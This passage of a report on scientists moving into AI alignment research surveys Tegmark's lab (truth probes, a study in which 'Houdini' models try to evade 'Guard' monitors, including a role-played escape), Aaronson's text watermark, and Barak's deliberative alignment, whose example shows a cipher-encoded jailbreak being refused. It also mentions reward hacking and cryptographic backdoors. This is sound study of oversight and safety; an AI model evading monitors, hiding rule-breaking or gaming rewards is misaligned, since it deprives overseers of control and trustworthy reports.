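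The professor could speed this up by persuading current students to switch, but they have reasons to refuse. In *Physics PhD student perspectives on the importance and difficulty* (2023), which analysed 20 interviews, nine students said that joining a research group meant a long commitment to one topic. *Data-Driven by Design* (2026), on graduate education in physics, lists limited funding, personal ties and lost time as barriers to changing adviser and group. A student whose adviser changes subject may face the funding limits and lost time even without changing groups, since a grant for cosmology can't easily pay for work on language models. Other students welcome a change. Some of those in *Modeling when and how physics PhD students search for a research group* (2024) had joined a group to try out its research, thinking they might leave, and then moved to one that suited their interests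 better. These studies are about students choosing groups, though, and a laboratory whose head changes field may lose or keep people for other reasons.

A professor new to alignment may also judge its research problems poorly and let a student spend two years on one that somebody has already solved. Graduates may take jobs unrelated to alignment, which is a real risk because they learn the skills that commercial machine learning companies pay for.

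### Max Tegmark's turn from physics

Max Tegmark's laboratory at MIT went through all these stages in about nine years. According to MIT's *Max Tegmark*, he spent his first quarter-century in research mainly on cosmology and quantum information. He was worried about AI before he did research on it. *Max Tegmark on how a ‘put-up-or-shut-up’ resolution led him to work* (Wiblin and Harris, 2022) describes how he founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, in 2014, and resolved on New Year's Day 2015 to stop complaining about things he wasn't trying to fix. The institute's campaigns count as advocacy.

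The research followed about a year later. At the start of 2021, Tegmark said in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Max Tegmark* that he had moved his MIT research from physics to machine learning almost five years earlier, which puts the move in 2016. His papers fit that date. *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* came out in August 2016, and the earliest of the 37 papers in ML Anthology's list of his work in machine-learning venues, *Tegmark, Max*, is from 2017.

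What paid for the first years is less clear. Tegmark recalled that colleagues were polite but seemed to wonder whether he had lost his mind. He and a few others gradually won over more of the physics department, and by early 2021 the US National Science Foundation had given $20 million over five years for an institute on AI and physics. That grant, which several universities shared, came years too late to have prompted his move. Some people who later worked with him brought their own funding, such as the student Eric Michaud, who held a National Science Foundation fellowship. A student with a personal fellowship is much freer to follow a professor into a new subject than one paid from an old grant.

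The laboratory's early projects were still close to physics. Tegmark's favourite, AI Feynman, turned 100 equations from a well-known set of physics textbooks into tables of numbers and used a program to recover each equation from its table. The program first trained a neural network to imitate the unknown formula. It then tested the network for simplifying properties, such as symmetries, and used them to break the formula into smaller pieces. It recovered all 100 equations. Tegmark saw this as a first step towards safe AI, because people could check a formula in a way they could not check the network. But a textbook equation is far simpler than what a language model has learned, and nobody has yet turned a whole language model into formulas.

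Of the 37 entries in the list, six date from before 2022 and 31 from 2022 to 2025. That is roughly the delay one would expect from a laboratory that changed direction in 2016 and had to train or recruit new people. Tailin Wu and Silviu-Marian Udrescu, the first authors on the 2019 and 2020 entries, did not co-write any of the later papers. Tegmark is not first author on any of the 37. The rise slightly exaggerates the change, because a few papers appear twice, as a workshop version and a final one, and machine learning as a whole was growing fast. Some of the papers are also not alignment research. Two on physics-inspired generative models, for instance, aimed to make AI better rather than safer.

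### Maps, truth and oversight

The laboratory's work on language models became prominent in the autumn of 2023. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a map of the world from Llama 2, a family of language models that Meta had released for anyone to download. When a model reads a name, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Gurnee and Tegmark fed the models nearly 40,000 names of places around the world and recorded the activations. They fitted a *probe*, here a weighted sum of the activations, to predict each place's latitude and longitude.

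The probe for the largest model explained 91% of the variation in location for names not used to fit it. It did nearly as well for places in the United States (86%) but much worse for New York City (36%), where most of the names are obscure. Similar probes predicted when historical figures died (84%), when songs, films and books came out (89%) and when newspapers ran a headline (75%). A more flexible probe barely improved on these figures, so the information was there in a simple form.

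However, a probe can find more structure than the model has. If the activations showed only which country a place is in, the probe could learn each country's location from its training examples, and the map would come from the probe rather than the model. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore trained probes with whole countries left out. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. Chance would give 50%. In the largest model, the share was 7% normally and 16% for the left-out countries. The probe tended to put a left-out country in the right direction but at the wrong spot, which they took as weak evidence that the model has its own map. They also found single neurons that tracked location or date. When they fixed one such neuron at different values in the smallest model, the model's prediction of the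 decade of a famous song, book or film changed.

The method matters more for alignment when it is applied to honesty than when it is used to find where a language model places Los Angeles on a map. In *The Geometry of Truth*, a second study from the same month, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a difference between a model's activations for true and false statements. If the activations show that a statement is false while the model presents it as true, a probe might catch the lie.

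Earlier probes of this kind had failed in basic ways, for instance on sentences containing the word "not". One worry was that they detected likely text rather than true text. Marks and Tegmark used short, uncontroversial statements about cities, translations and numbers, and included negated ones because a negated statement can be likely text and still be false. For example, the largest Llama 2 model rates "France" as the most likely next word after "The city of Paris is not in", although that would make the sentence false. Truth and likelihood had a correlation of −0.89 across the negated translations, so a probe that tracked only likelihood would have done very badly on them.

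Their probe was simple. If μ⁺ is the average of the activations for true statements and μ⁻ the average for false ones, the direction of truth is

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻.

Probes fitted on one subject often worked on others, and this one did about as well as more elaborate methods. Marks and Tegmark then changed the activations as the model ran and got it to treat false statements as true, and true ones as false. This is better evidence than a probe's accuracy because it shows that the model's answers depend on what the researchers found. In a middle-sized model, statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" separated into true and false along opposite directions, while in the largest model they separated along the same direction. These results concern simple facts the models had almost certainly learned. It is harder to determine whether a model's activations would reveal a lie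 about its own plans.

The third study, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked how well a weaker AI can supervise a stronger one. Three MIT researchers, Joshua Engels, David Baek and Subhash Kantamneni, were equal first authors. They set language models against each other in games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from evading it, and rated the players with Elo scores, as in chess. If the Guard's score is *E*ɢ and the Houdini's is *E*ʜ, the Guard wins with probability

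*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*ʜ − *E*ɢ)/400)).

A Guard 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time. Some developers hope to do better by supervising in stages, with a trusted model checking a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Every stage has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage.

Suppose the final model is 400 points stronger than the first Guard, but the game favours Guards by 300 points. In a single stage, the Guard is effectively 100 points behind and wins 36% of the time. With two stages of 200 points, each Guard is effectively 100 points ahead and wins 64% of the time, so both win 41% of the time. Adding stages helps only up to a point, because each one is another chance to fail. With four stages, all the Guards win only 33% of the time.

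Engels and colleagues estimated how often supervision would succeed across a 400-point gap in general ability in four games. The rate was 52% for debate, in which two models argue and a judge decides who is right, 13.5% for Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden enemy, 10% for finding flaws that another model had hidden in computer code, and 9.4% for a role-played escape from an AI company. Larger gaps lowered all four rates. These figures should not be read as forecasts, because a role-played escape differs from a real one and the hidden flaws were cruder than real ones. But they help developers consider how much supervision would be enough in quantitative terms, whereas earlier arguments for staged supervision were mostly qualitative.

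The laboratory also published results that cast doubt on a tool its own field had come to rely on. Kantamneni (2025), in *Towards AI Safety via Interpretability and Oversight*, a master's thesis under Tegmark, tested *sparse autoencoders*, networks that split another network's activations into parts intended to be understandable to people. If the parts were as meaningful as researchers hoped, they should have made better probes, especially when examples were few or badly labelled. Probes built from them sometimes beat simpler methods, but not consistently. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher from outside the laboratory, co-authored the conference paper on this work. Collaborators like Nanda can give a physicist's students expert judgement that their supervisor may lack.

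### Did the professor or the students drive the change?

Students who already cared about alignment may have sought Tegmark out. If so, some of these papers would have appeared anyway under another professor. The Tegmark AI Safety Group's website opens with an appeal to people who are excited about AI but concerned about humanity losing control of it.

The order of events supports this reading for the two best-known collaborators. Wes Gurnee spent the winter of 2022–23 in the training programme MATS, under Nanda, and worked with Tegmark after that, according to MATS's *Wes Gurnee*. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, which Gurnee wrote with Nanda and others but without Tegmark, had already applied probes to language models. MATS credits the paper with 331 citations. Gurnee was not formally Tegmark's student. He wrote his doctoral thesis, *Towards an Artificial Neuroscience* (2025), under Dimitris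 Bertsimas of MIT's Operations Research Center. Bertsimas and a grant from Open Philanthropy supported him during the study of space and time.

Samuel Marks was not a member of Tegmark's laboratory. By his own account, he finished a Harvard doctorate in number theory in May 2023 and then joined David Bau's group at Northeastern University to work on interpretability. According to MATS's *Sam Marks*, he had been in the summer 2022 cohort of the same training programme, more than a year before the paper on truth came out. Both men had supervisors, funding and a subject before they worked with Tegmark, and both would probably have published on interpretability without him.

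Michaud's case is less clear-cut. His CV shows that he spent the summer of 2020 as an intern at Russell's centre in Berkeley, where he wrote a paper with Russell on understanding the rewards that machines learn. He began his doctorate under Tegmark the following year. So he too had come to alignment before joining Tegmark, and a count of researchers trained by senior scientists could include him under both Russell and Tegmark. But he took his doctorate in a physics department, where few professors would have accepted a thesis on the inner workings of neural networks. Without Tegmark, he might have spent those four years on something else.

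There is also evidence that Tegmark led his students. In the interview of early 2021, before Michaud arrived, he was already describing his research as an effort to demystify the black box, under the slogan "intelligible intelligence". That same year, Ziming Liu's first paper with him was on combining physics with machine learning. By 2022 Liu was leading papers on *grokking*, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns the general rule. Liu seems to have changed direction while in the laboratory, but Michaud co-authored the grokking papers and may have influenced him as much as Tegmark did.

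The dates suggest that Tegmark chose the general aim and that the people who joined him brought much of the method. He wanted to open the black box years before anyone in his laboratory was probing Llama 2. The first of his listed papers with "language models" in its title is Gurnee's, from about seven years after the turn. Part of that delay came from the lack of such models to study in 2016, not from the time needed to train students. The work went quickly once people who already knew the tools arrived. Gurnee's paper with Tegmark came out less than a year after Gurnee finished at MATS. A professor who takes in trained people skips the slowest part of changing a laboratory's subject, but can claim less of the credit for their work.

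It is harder to measure what the laboratory gave the students than what they brought to it. Gurnee and Tegmark thanked Marks, Michaud and Liu for discussions, so by 2023 there was a circle of people around MIT who could criticise one another's work. The laboratory also had places for students with no other obvious way into the field. Tegmark supervised Lad's master's thesis, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Progress Towards Quantitative AI Safety* (2024), and Kantamneni's a year later. A recruit without a research group, such as Hinton, cannot offer students such places.

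Most of those whose later careers are known have stayed in the field. Gurnee joined the interpretability team at Anthropic, where Marks now leads a safety team. Engels went from Tegmark's group to Google DeepMind's safety and alignment team, according to MATS's *Joshua Engels (Josh)*. Michaud spent the summer of 2025 at the interpretability company Goodfire. SCAI's *Subhash Kantamneni* (2025) reports that Berkeley had accepted Kantamneni for a doctorate, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 interpretability paper that he wrote with Gurnee and others. This record is selective, because MATS writes profiles of people who stay in alignment, and a student who left Tegmark's group for work outside the field would be much harder to find.

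A fairer test would compare students whom such a laboratory barely admitted with those it barely rejected. If most of the rejected students also ended up in alignment, the professor mattered little. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for Tegmark's group or any other in alignment. Until someone does, the laboratory's papers are best read as an upper limit on what his move added. Michaud's doctorate is more likely to reflect Tegmark's influence than the studies of maps and truth are.

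## How long the funding and the commitment lasted

A laboratory that changes subject one student at a time needs about five years to finish, and few grants last that long. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) puts the median grant at large American research universities at $300,000 over three years. Grants of more than six years are very rare. The usual worry about short funding is that scientists who must show results soon will choose work that is sure to produce some, and a newcomer to alignment can't be sure of producing any.

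### Howard Hughes investigators

The best-known evidence for longer support comes from *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009), which compares life scientists under two American funders. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), a government agency, mostly pays for specific projects for three to five years, and a scientist whose project fails will struggle to renew the grant. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private non-profit, chooses people instead of projects and lets them change direction. In the period of the study it usually appointed them for five years at a time, and it has since extended the term to seven. If it doesn't renew an appointment, it keeps paying for two more years while the scientist looks for other money.

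The institute is also lenient at first. It ended 15.5% of the appointments in the study after the first term, and 28.3% of the remaining ones after the second. Scientists who had published more highly cited papers were more likely to win a second renewal, but their papers made no detectable difference to the first renewal. An investigator could therefore spend several years on something that didn't work.

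Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom the institute had appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes in the same fields, who depended mostly on NIH grants. Because the institute picks people who are already successful, they estimated each prize winner's chance of being appointed and gave more weight to those who had resembled the institute's choices. A prize winner with a 50% chance counted 19 times as much as one with a 5% chance. They dropped 49 people who had no good counterpart in the other group, then compared how much each group's output had changed.

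The preferred estimate is that an appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39%. The increase was 55% for papers in the top 5% by citations and 97% for those in the top 1%. But the investigators also published about a third more flops, meaning papers that did worse than anything they had written before the appointment. If the institute had merely picked rising stars, flops should have become rarer. The increase in both hits and flops suggests that the investigators were taking bigger risks.

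The most useful finding for a funder of alignment research is that the benefit took four or five years to appear. The two groups' output stayed close for the first three years after the appointments, and only later did the Hughes investigators produce more. A funder who compared the groups at the end of a three-year grant would have concluded that the extra freedom had no effect.

Besides longer funding, however, Hughes investigators had more money, more freedom, better feedback and more prestige, and they did not publish more papers per dollar. The 97% estimate covers all these differences together, so a funder can't use it to predict the effect of two extra years alone. According to a critique on the science blog Nintil, it is doubtful that any weighting could make the two groups comparable. Before their appointments, the Hughes scientists had averaged 8.5 papers in the top 1%, compared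 with 3.7 for the prize winners. Fewer than a tenth of standard NIH grants run for three years or less, according to the same critique, so the contrast in length was smaller than the study implied. The Hughes scientists also stayed in biology, where their freedom let them take risks close to what they already knew, which is easier than starting again in another field.

### What professors would do with more time

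Myers and Tham tried to isolate the effect of grant length with a survey. They asked professors across the sciences how a hypothetical grant would change their work, and randomly varied its size and length. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take on risky projects but had no such effect on untenured ones, who perhaps can't risk a failure however long the money lasts. Making a grant 15% to 30% larger or longer changed the share of professors who chose a given strategy by only one or two percentage points.

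The professors also cared much more about money than time. On average they would give up only about $50,000 to extend a grant by a year. Myers and Tham model the value of a grant of *A* dollars over *D* years as proportional to

*A*^0.8 × *D*^0.2.

Doubling the money then makes a grant 74% more valuable, while spreading the same money over twice as many years makes it only 15% more valuable.

People may act differently with a real grant than they say they would with an imaginary one. A biologist who expects to win the next grant also has little reason to fear the end of this one. Someone moving into alignment has had far fewer funders to turn to, so the end date may matter more to them. In the survey, professors offered larger grants were more likely to say they would expand their existing projects, while those offered smaller grants were more likely to say they would try something less related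 to their current work, which is a reason for caution about recruiting with generous, unrestricted money.

### The price of a change of direction

A funder can instead reserve the money for the new subject, as the NIH does when it sets aside funds for a neglected topic and invites applications. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these invitations to estimate how much money it takes to get scientists to change topics.

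He scored how similar each invitation was to a scientist's earlier papers, counting the topics they shared and giving more weight to rare ones. Scientists mostly applied when the topic was very close to their own. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Larger sums also attracted more applicants, but money mattered much less than similarity.

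Myers calculated from these choices that a scientist would need about four times as much expected grant funding to accept a topic one standard deviation further from earlier work. That is a short distance. For someone who had just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, it is roughly the difference between next testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys and testing a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV. In an earlier draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), the estimate for such a move was an extra $1 million a year.

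The high cost of moving a virologist from one monkey vaccine to another doesn't show that moving a quantum theorist into alignment is unaffordable. The estimate describes small moves and can't be extended to one so large. It also comes from a field where a single piece of equipment often costs more than $100,000, while a theorist who changes subject needs little that is new except knowledge. A funder also needs to find only a few scientists who are already nearly willing to move, rather than persuade the average one. Myers found that the scientists who pursued the NIH's targeted money may have been productive enough to more than offset the extra cost.

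### Scott Aaronson's leave at OpenAI

Scott Aaronson was among the scientists who were nearly willing to work on alignment. When readers of his blog asked what would bring him into the field, he replied that money wasn't the main thing. He wanted a technical question, even a small one, that he might be able to answer and on which he had an unusual angle. He said he had a terrible record of working on things just because he felt he should. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, read the exchange and asked whether he was serious.

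In June 2022, Aaronson announced in *OpenAI!* that he would take a year's leave from the University of Texas at Austin to study what computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems, could contribute to AI safety. The commitment was light. He would work mostly from home in Texas, travel occasionally to the San Francisco office, and keep 30% of his time for his quantum computing centre and his students there. After the year, he planned to return to quantum computing, which he called his main intellectual love. OpenAI hired him as a temporary contractor and gave him no shares.

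Aaronson also had no project yet. He named three possibilities: how a machine can learn when one wrong move might be fatal, what counts as an explanation of a neural network's output and how hard it is to find one, and how a weak system can check the behaviour of a stronger one. Unlike Russell and Murfet, who had each arrived with a method and a question to apply it to, Aaronson had a method but still needed a question. He spent the week before his leave began meeting AI safety researchers to look for one.

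The leave grew to two academic years, from 2022 to 2024. Its best-known product was a *watermark*, a hidden statistical signal that identifies text written by a language model. The watermark was not among his three possibilities, although he had mentioned AI-written spam and propaganda as concerns. He described the method in a public lecture in November 2022, only about five months after he started.

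### How the watermark works

A language model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability and then picks one at random in line with those probabilities. Aaronson's method replaces the random pick with one that only looks random. A formula combines a secret key, the last few tokens and each candidate token to produce a number *r* between 0 and 1 for that candidate. If *p* is the probability the model gave the candidate, the program chooses the one with the largest value of

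*r*^(1/*p*).

Suppose the text so far is "She ordered a cup of", and the model gives "coffee" a probability of 75% and "tea" 25%. If the formula produces 0.6 for "coffee" and 0.8 for "tea", the scores are 0.6^(1/0.75) ≈ 0.51 and 0.8^(1/0.25) ≈ 0.41, so the program writes "coffee". If the formula had produced 0.9 for "tea", its score would have been about 0.66, and the program would have written "tea" instead. The exponent lowers the less likely word's score more, so that word needs a very high *r* to win.

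It holds it back by exactly the right amount. A token's score is below *x* when *r* is below *x*^*p*, and since *r* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, this happens with probability *x*^*p*. If the two tokens have probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the chance that the first one wins is

∫₀¹ *p*₁ *x*^(*p*₁−1) · *x*^(*p*₂) d*x* = *p*₁ ∫₀¹ *x*^(*p*₁+*p*₂−1) d*x* = *p*₁,

because *p*₁ and *p*₂ add up to 1. Across many different sentences the program still picks "coffee" three-quarters of the time in this situation. One reader of Aaronson's blog suspected that a watermark must force the text into some recognisable style, and asked whether it explained ChatGPT's cloying manner. The calculation shows why it needn't. Someone without the key sees the same mixture of words as before.

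Someone with the key can recompute *r* for every token in a document, without access to the model or the user's request. In human-written text, *r* is unrelated to the choice of words and averages 0.5. In watermarked text the average is higher, because a high *r* made each token more likely to be chosen. A chosen token with probability *p* has an average *r* of 1/(1 + *p*), so the average in the example is 0.75/1.75 + 0.25/1.25, or about 0.63. Over 100 tokens, the average for human writing would fall between 0.44 and 0.56 about 95% of the time, so 0.63 would stand out clearly. Aaronson's test adds up ln(1/(1 − *r*)) instead of taking a plain average, which gives more weight to values close to 1.

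The signal is weak where the text is predictable. If the model is 99% sure of each token, the average *r* rises only to about 0.507, and a detector using the plain average would need about 30,000 tokens to reach the confidence it reached with 100 in the first case. A short factual answer may therefore carry almost no watermark. A user can also erase the signal by having a second model rewrite the text, since that model chooses its words without the key.

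### Why OpenAI did not deploy it

In May 2024 Aaronson wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that he would spend part of his last months at the company trying to get the watermark into use, after a long delay. OpenAI never deployed it. A year later he explained that this was partly because the company feared losing customers. A student who wants to hide that a chatbot helped with an essay can use another company's chatbot, so the first company to adopt a watermark may lose users without making AI text much easier to detect overall.

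Google DeepMind went ahead with a similar method called SynthID. It too uses a secret key to influence which of the likely tokens the model writes, but picks the token through a series of knockout rounds. Aaronson called it very similar to his proposal, though the resemblance alone doesn't show where Google's engineers got the idea. When he wrote about it in 2025, people still had to apply to Google for the detection tool, which limited its use.

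SynthID shows that this kind of watermark can work in a commercial product, so OpenAI's decision is little evidence against the quality of Aaronson's idea. A longer leave wouldn't have helped much either, because the obstacle was the company's fear of losing customers. The watermark helps people catch cheating, spam and propaganda, but it doesn't make a model more likely to do what its developers intend. Under a strict definition of alignment research, Aaronson's most successful project at OpenAI therefore adds little to his alignment output.

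The rest of the leave is harder to assess because Aaronson had warned at the start that he would not share proprietary information, so he may have done useful work that outsiders can't see. By May 2024, when OpenAI was breaking up the team he had joined, he had identified several open problems in complexity theory that bear on AI safety. He presented one class of them in a talk called *Circuit Conspiracies*. Problems of this class arise in interpretability and also in his earlier field, in the search for experiments in which a quantum computer outperforms ordinary ones.

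In 2022 he planned to return to quantum computing after a year. Two years later he said he had made a huge mistake by mostly avoiding the subject of AI risk for 15 years. He said he would redirect at least some of his academic work to it, recruit students and apply for grants. If this senior theorist's change of direction lasts, it may prove more valuable than anything he finished at OpenAI.

### The Texas group

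Good Ventures records the 2025 grant as $1,650,000 over three years to the University of Texas at Austin, for research led by Aaronson on AI safety and computational complexity. That is $550,000 a year, about half the annual rate of the first grant to Russell's centre at Berkeley. The three-year total is a third of what Colbourn wanted to offer one fellow for one year.

In *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More*, Aaronson said he would use the funding to build a group of students and postdoctoral researchers. Two doctoral students and several undergraduates were already working with him. The group's topics came from his time at OpenAI and included interpretability, cryptographic backdoors (hidden triggers that someone plants in a network and protects with cryptography), and how a network behaves on data unlike its training examples. The group would also act as a "consulting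 shop" for alignment researchers with problems in theoretical computer science.

From the start, some of the group's members were working closely with the Alignment Research Center, Paul Christiano's organisation in Berkeley, which he founded and which is trying to develop algorithms that explain what neural networks do. The centre also takes visiting students and postdoctoral researchers, usually for ten weeks. Students in Austin could therefore get criticism from people who had worked on alignment for years, as Aaronson could at OpenAI.

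Three years is still short for a plan that depends on doctoral students. Aaronson invited new ones to apply in December 2025, so they would normally begin in the autumn of 2026, when less than two years of the grant would remain, not enough to cover a doctorate. The university might support them by other means, or the funder might renew the grant. But even a renewal can disrupt a laboratory if it comes late. Tham (2020) studied laboratories whose NIH renewals were delayed and found that their spending fell by more than 20% in an average month over the two years around the delay, and by more than 90% at the worst point. Most of the cut was in payments to staff. Laboratories with other grants were less affected, which is a reason for a new alignment group to have more than one funder.

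Money may also have affected how Aaronson divided his time. When he announced the alignment grant, he had applied for several others to continue his quantum research, but he feared that the US National Science Foundation might be closed or left very weak. If quantum funding was shrinking when the alignment grant arrived, the grant would have given him more reason to work on alignment than the same sum in an ordinary year.

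### One scientist, two arrangements

Aaronson's talent, reputation and home field were the same in both periods, so they cannot explain a difference between them. The second commitment was longer, but it also brought students, moved the work from a company to a university and left him free to publish. He began it with two years' experience and a list of problems, neither of which he had in 2022. The pivot penalty falls mainly on a scientist's first papers in a new field, so the second period should go better even if its length makes no difference.

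It is too early to judge the grant by comparing numbers of papers. In late 2026 it is only about halfway through, and doctoral students who applied the previous December have barely started. The early work has to come from Aaronson, his existing students and any postdoctoral researchers who arrived first. Hughes investigators took four or five years to pull ahead, even though they were continuing in their own field with laboratories already running.

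By 2028, a simple count of papers would unfairly favor long grants, because they pay for more work. Aaronson gave OpenAI about 70% of his time for two years while on leave, or 1.4 years of full-time work. A group averaging five people for three years would put in 15, more than ten times as much. If the group wrote five times as many papers as he did, it would have produced less than half as much per year of work. But papers per year of work would be too harsh a measure on its own, because students learn slowly at first and the grant also pays for training researchers.

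There is also a selection effect, because people extend commitments that are going well. Across many recruits, this would make long commitments look productive even if their length did nothing. Aaronson and OpenAI presumably agreed to a second year because the first had gone well enough, and Open Philanthropy made its grant after he had shown for two years that he could and would work on the subject. If the first few months had been disappointing, he might have gone home after a year without starting a group.

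Aaronson had a workable watermark about five months into his leave, so a short commitment can be enough when a problem suits the scientist's existing skills and needs no assistants. Colbourn's one-year fellowship could be long enough for work of that kind. The questions Aaronson listed at the outset took longer. Interpretability was on the list in 2022, and three years later he was still recruiting people to work on its theory. If he had returned to quantum computing in 2023, as he originally planned, he would still have produced the watermark but probably would not have built a research group.

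A short leave may be most useful as a trial. Aaronson risked little, because he kept his professorship, and a funder could see what he would do before committing $1.65 million. A tenured professor on leave already has a permanent job, so the length of the contract matters less for income than for deciding which problems are worth starting. This fits the survey by Myers and Tham, in which only tenured professors became bolder when they had longer grants.

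A proper test would give similar scientists the same work and yearly budget, and randomly assign how long each is funded. Myers and Tham judged such an experiment far too expensive to run themselves, since even 100 grants of the usual size would cost $30 million. For a funder that intended to make the grants anyway, the only added cost would be the extra years of funding.

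## Whether the scientist had an institutional home

An *institutional home* is the university, company or institute that employs a recruit for alignment work. It can provide nearby colleagues who know which ideas have already failed, whereas a grant only pays for the scientist's time. It may also supply a salary, computing, models to study and a reason to continue when the first idea doesn't work.

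Tenured professors already have a salary, but for those who do experiments, access to computing power and models also matters a great deal. Outsiders can download some language models and examine every number in them, as Gurnee and Tegmark did with Llama 2, but companies keep the internals of their strongest models secret. Someone who wants to change how a company trains such a model has to work there or persuade people who do. A theorist can manage without this access, and may gain more from a colleague who can tell whether a theorem applies to any real system.

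An institutional home gives a scientist a reason to continue with alignment. A professor working alone on alignment has lectures to give, old collaborators to answer, and a home field where results come more easily. An employer who expects alignment work removes some of this competition for the scientist's time.

Companies have the best models and the most computing power, but Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* argues that they often have weaker incentives to fund basic safety science than to improve their products, especially when the benefits of that science are distant or spread across society. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, supports academic and non-profit researchers for that reason. If the argument is right, a scientist who joins a company should do best on problems whose solutions also improve the product.

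### Boaz Barak at OpenAI

Boaz Barak comes from the same branch of computer science as Aaronson. His profile at Harvard's Kempner Institute lists cryptography, computational complexity and the foundations of machine learning among his interests. He was previously a principal researcher at Microsoft. He now describes himself as a professor at Harvard and a member of OpenAI's technical staff, working on its alignment team. He wrote on his website that he would be at both places from the autumn of 2025.

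His best-known work on alignment is *deliberative alignment*, which OpenAI published in December 2024 with him as one of 15 authors. The method addresses two weaknesses in how chatbots are usually taught to refuse dangerous requests. Developers write rules and use them to label examples of good and bad answers, but the chatbot sees only the examples and has to infer the rules. It also has to answer at once, even when a request is borderline. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) gives these as two reasons why chatbots comply with some harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones.

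Barak and his co-authors started with a model trained to be helpful without any safety examples, then taught it the text of the rules and trained it to reason about them before answering. For each practice request, they gave the model the relevant rules, and it wrote out its reasoning and an answer. A second model, also given the rules, helped them filter out poor attempts. They then removed the rules from the requests and trained the first model to produce the same reasoning and answers, so it had to learn what the rules said. Finally, during reinforcement learning, the second model scored new answers, and the first learned to reason in ways that scored well. Nobody had to write or label the practice answers by hand.

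In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks in a simple cipher how to make a payment the police can't trace, and tells the model not to reveal the decoded text. The model decodes the request, notices the trick, recalls the policy on helping people break the law, and refuses.

A model that refuses everything would never give a harmful answer, so OpenAI tested o1, the first full model it trained this way, for both harmful answers and needless refusals. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) reports that an automatic grader checked how often the model avoided breaking company policy and how often it agreed to harmless requests. For one set of harmful requests, testers took the 200 conversations that a filter rated worst in each category from a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations. The harmless requests included a question about how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a program.

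OpenAI reported that o1 improved on both measures together, compared with its own GPT-4o and with models from Anthropic and Google. It also did well in situations unlike its safety training. But apart from its safety training, o1 also differed from those models by reasoning at length before every answer, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from knowing the rules.

Other researchers have taken up the method. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) traces unsafe behaviour that survives such training to the base model, and uses this finding to make the model safer while it runs. Outsiders can't easily repeat OpenAI's training, though, because it relied on private data and an expensive series of steps. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger thezvi accepted the results on refusals but thought they missed the larger worry that a model that can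 recite a policy against helping criminals might still pursue a goal of its own that no policy mentions.

Some of Barak's later work comes closer to that worry. In January 2026 he posted on OpenAI's alignment blog about *confessions*, in which a model answers and then writes a separate account of any instructions it broke. Training rewards that account only for honesty, so a model that cheated on a task would gain nothing by hiding it, provided the grader can tell an honest confession from a false one.

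Harvard gives Barak a steady flow of students, which OpenAI can't easily supply. He taught a course on AI safety in autumn 2025, and notes from it appear on his blog again in 2026. For one session in October 2025, he posted students' notes on a lecture by John Schulman about grading and reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing the task. One of the note-takers, a second-year undergraduate, was already researching attacks that get past a model's safety training. It is too early to know how many of these students will stay in alignment.

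### Barak and Aaronson as a matched pair

Aaronson and Barak are the most closely matched pair among the eight scientists. Both were established theoretical computer scientists who went to OpenAI to work on safety and kept their university posts.

| | Scott Aaronson | Boaz Barak |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier field | Quantum computing and complexity theory | Cryptography, complexity theory and foundations of machine learning |
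| Post at OpenAI | Temporary contractor, mostly at home in Texas | Member of the technical staff, in the alignment team |
| Best-known work there | A watermark for AI text | Deliberative alignment, with 14 co-authors |
| Main approach | Mathematical | Experimental |
| Did OpenAI use it? | No | Yes, in its o-series models |

One explanation for the last row is that Barak belonged to a team. His co-authors could prepare the data, run the training and put the result into a product, whereas Aaronson had to persuade other people to adopt a finished idea. Another explanation is that Barak chose experimental work. Deliberative alignment required no new theorem, and the team could try it on a model and see whether its behaviour improved. Many of the questions on Aaronson's original list could not be tested as quickly.

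These two explanations are hard to separate because experiments on a company's unreleased models need a team. Someone working alone in Austin could not have retrained o1. A theorist who sat with the team and kept proving theorems, or a remote contractor who ran experiments, would help tell the explanations apart, but neither is among the eight.

Neither explanation accounts for why OpenAI left the watermark unused. OpenAI feared losing customers, and it would have made the same decision if Aaronson had worked in San Francisco. Deliberative alignment made the product more pleasant to use, because the chatbot refused fewer harmless questions. The difference in adoption therefore fits Schmidt Sciences' argument about incentives at least as well as it fits an explanation based on the two men themselves.

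Timing also helped Barak. Deliberative alignment works on models that reason in words before they answer, and OpenAI released its first such model in September 2024, after Aaronson's leave had ended. Barak's existing interest in machine learning may have made the move into alignment easier too.

Adoption also doesn't measure personal contribution. OpenAI doesn't say what each of the 15 authors did, and the other 14 might have produced much the same method without Barak. The idea for the watermark was clearly Aaronson's. Barak is well ahead if we count methods in use, but Aaronson could be ahead if we count what would be missing had each man stayed at his university.

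### The end of the Superalignment team

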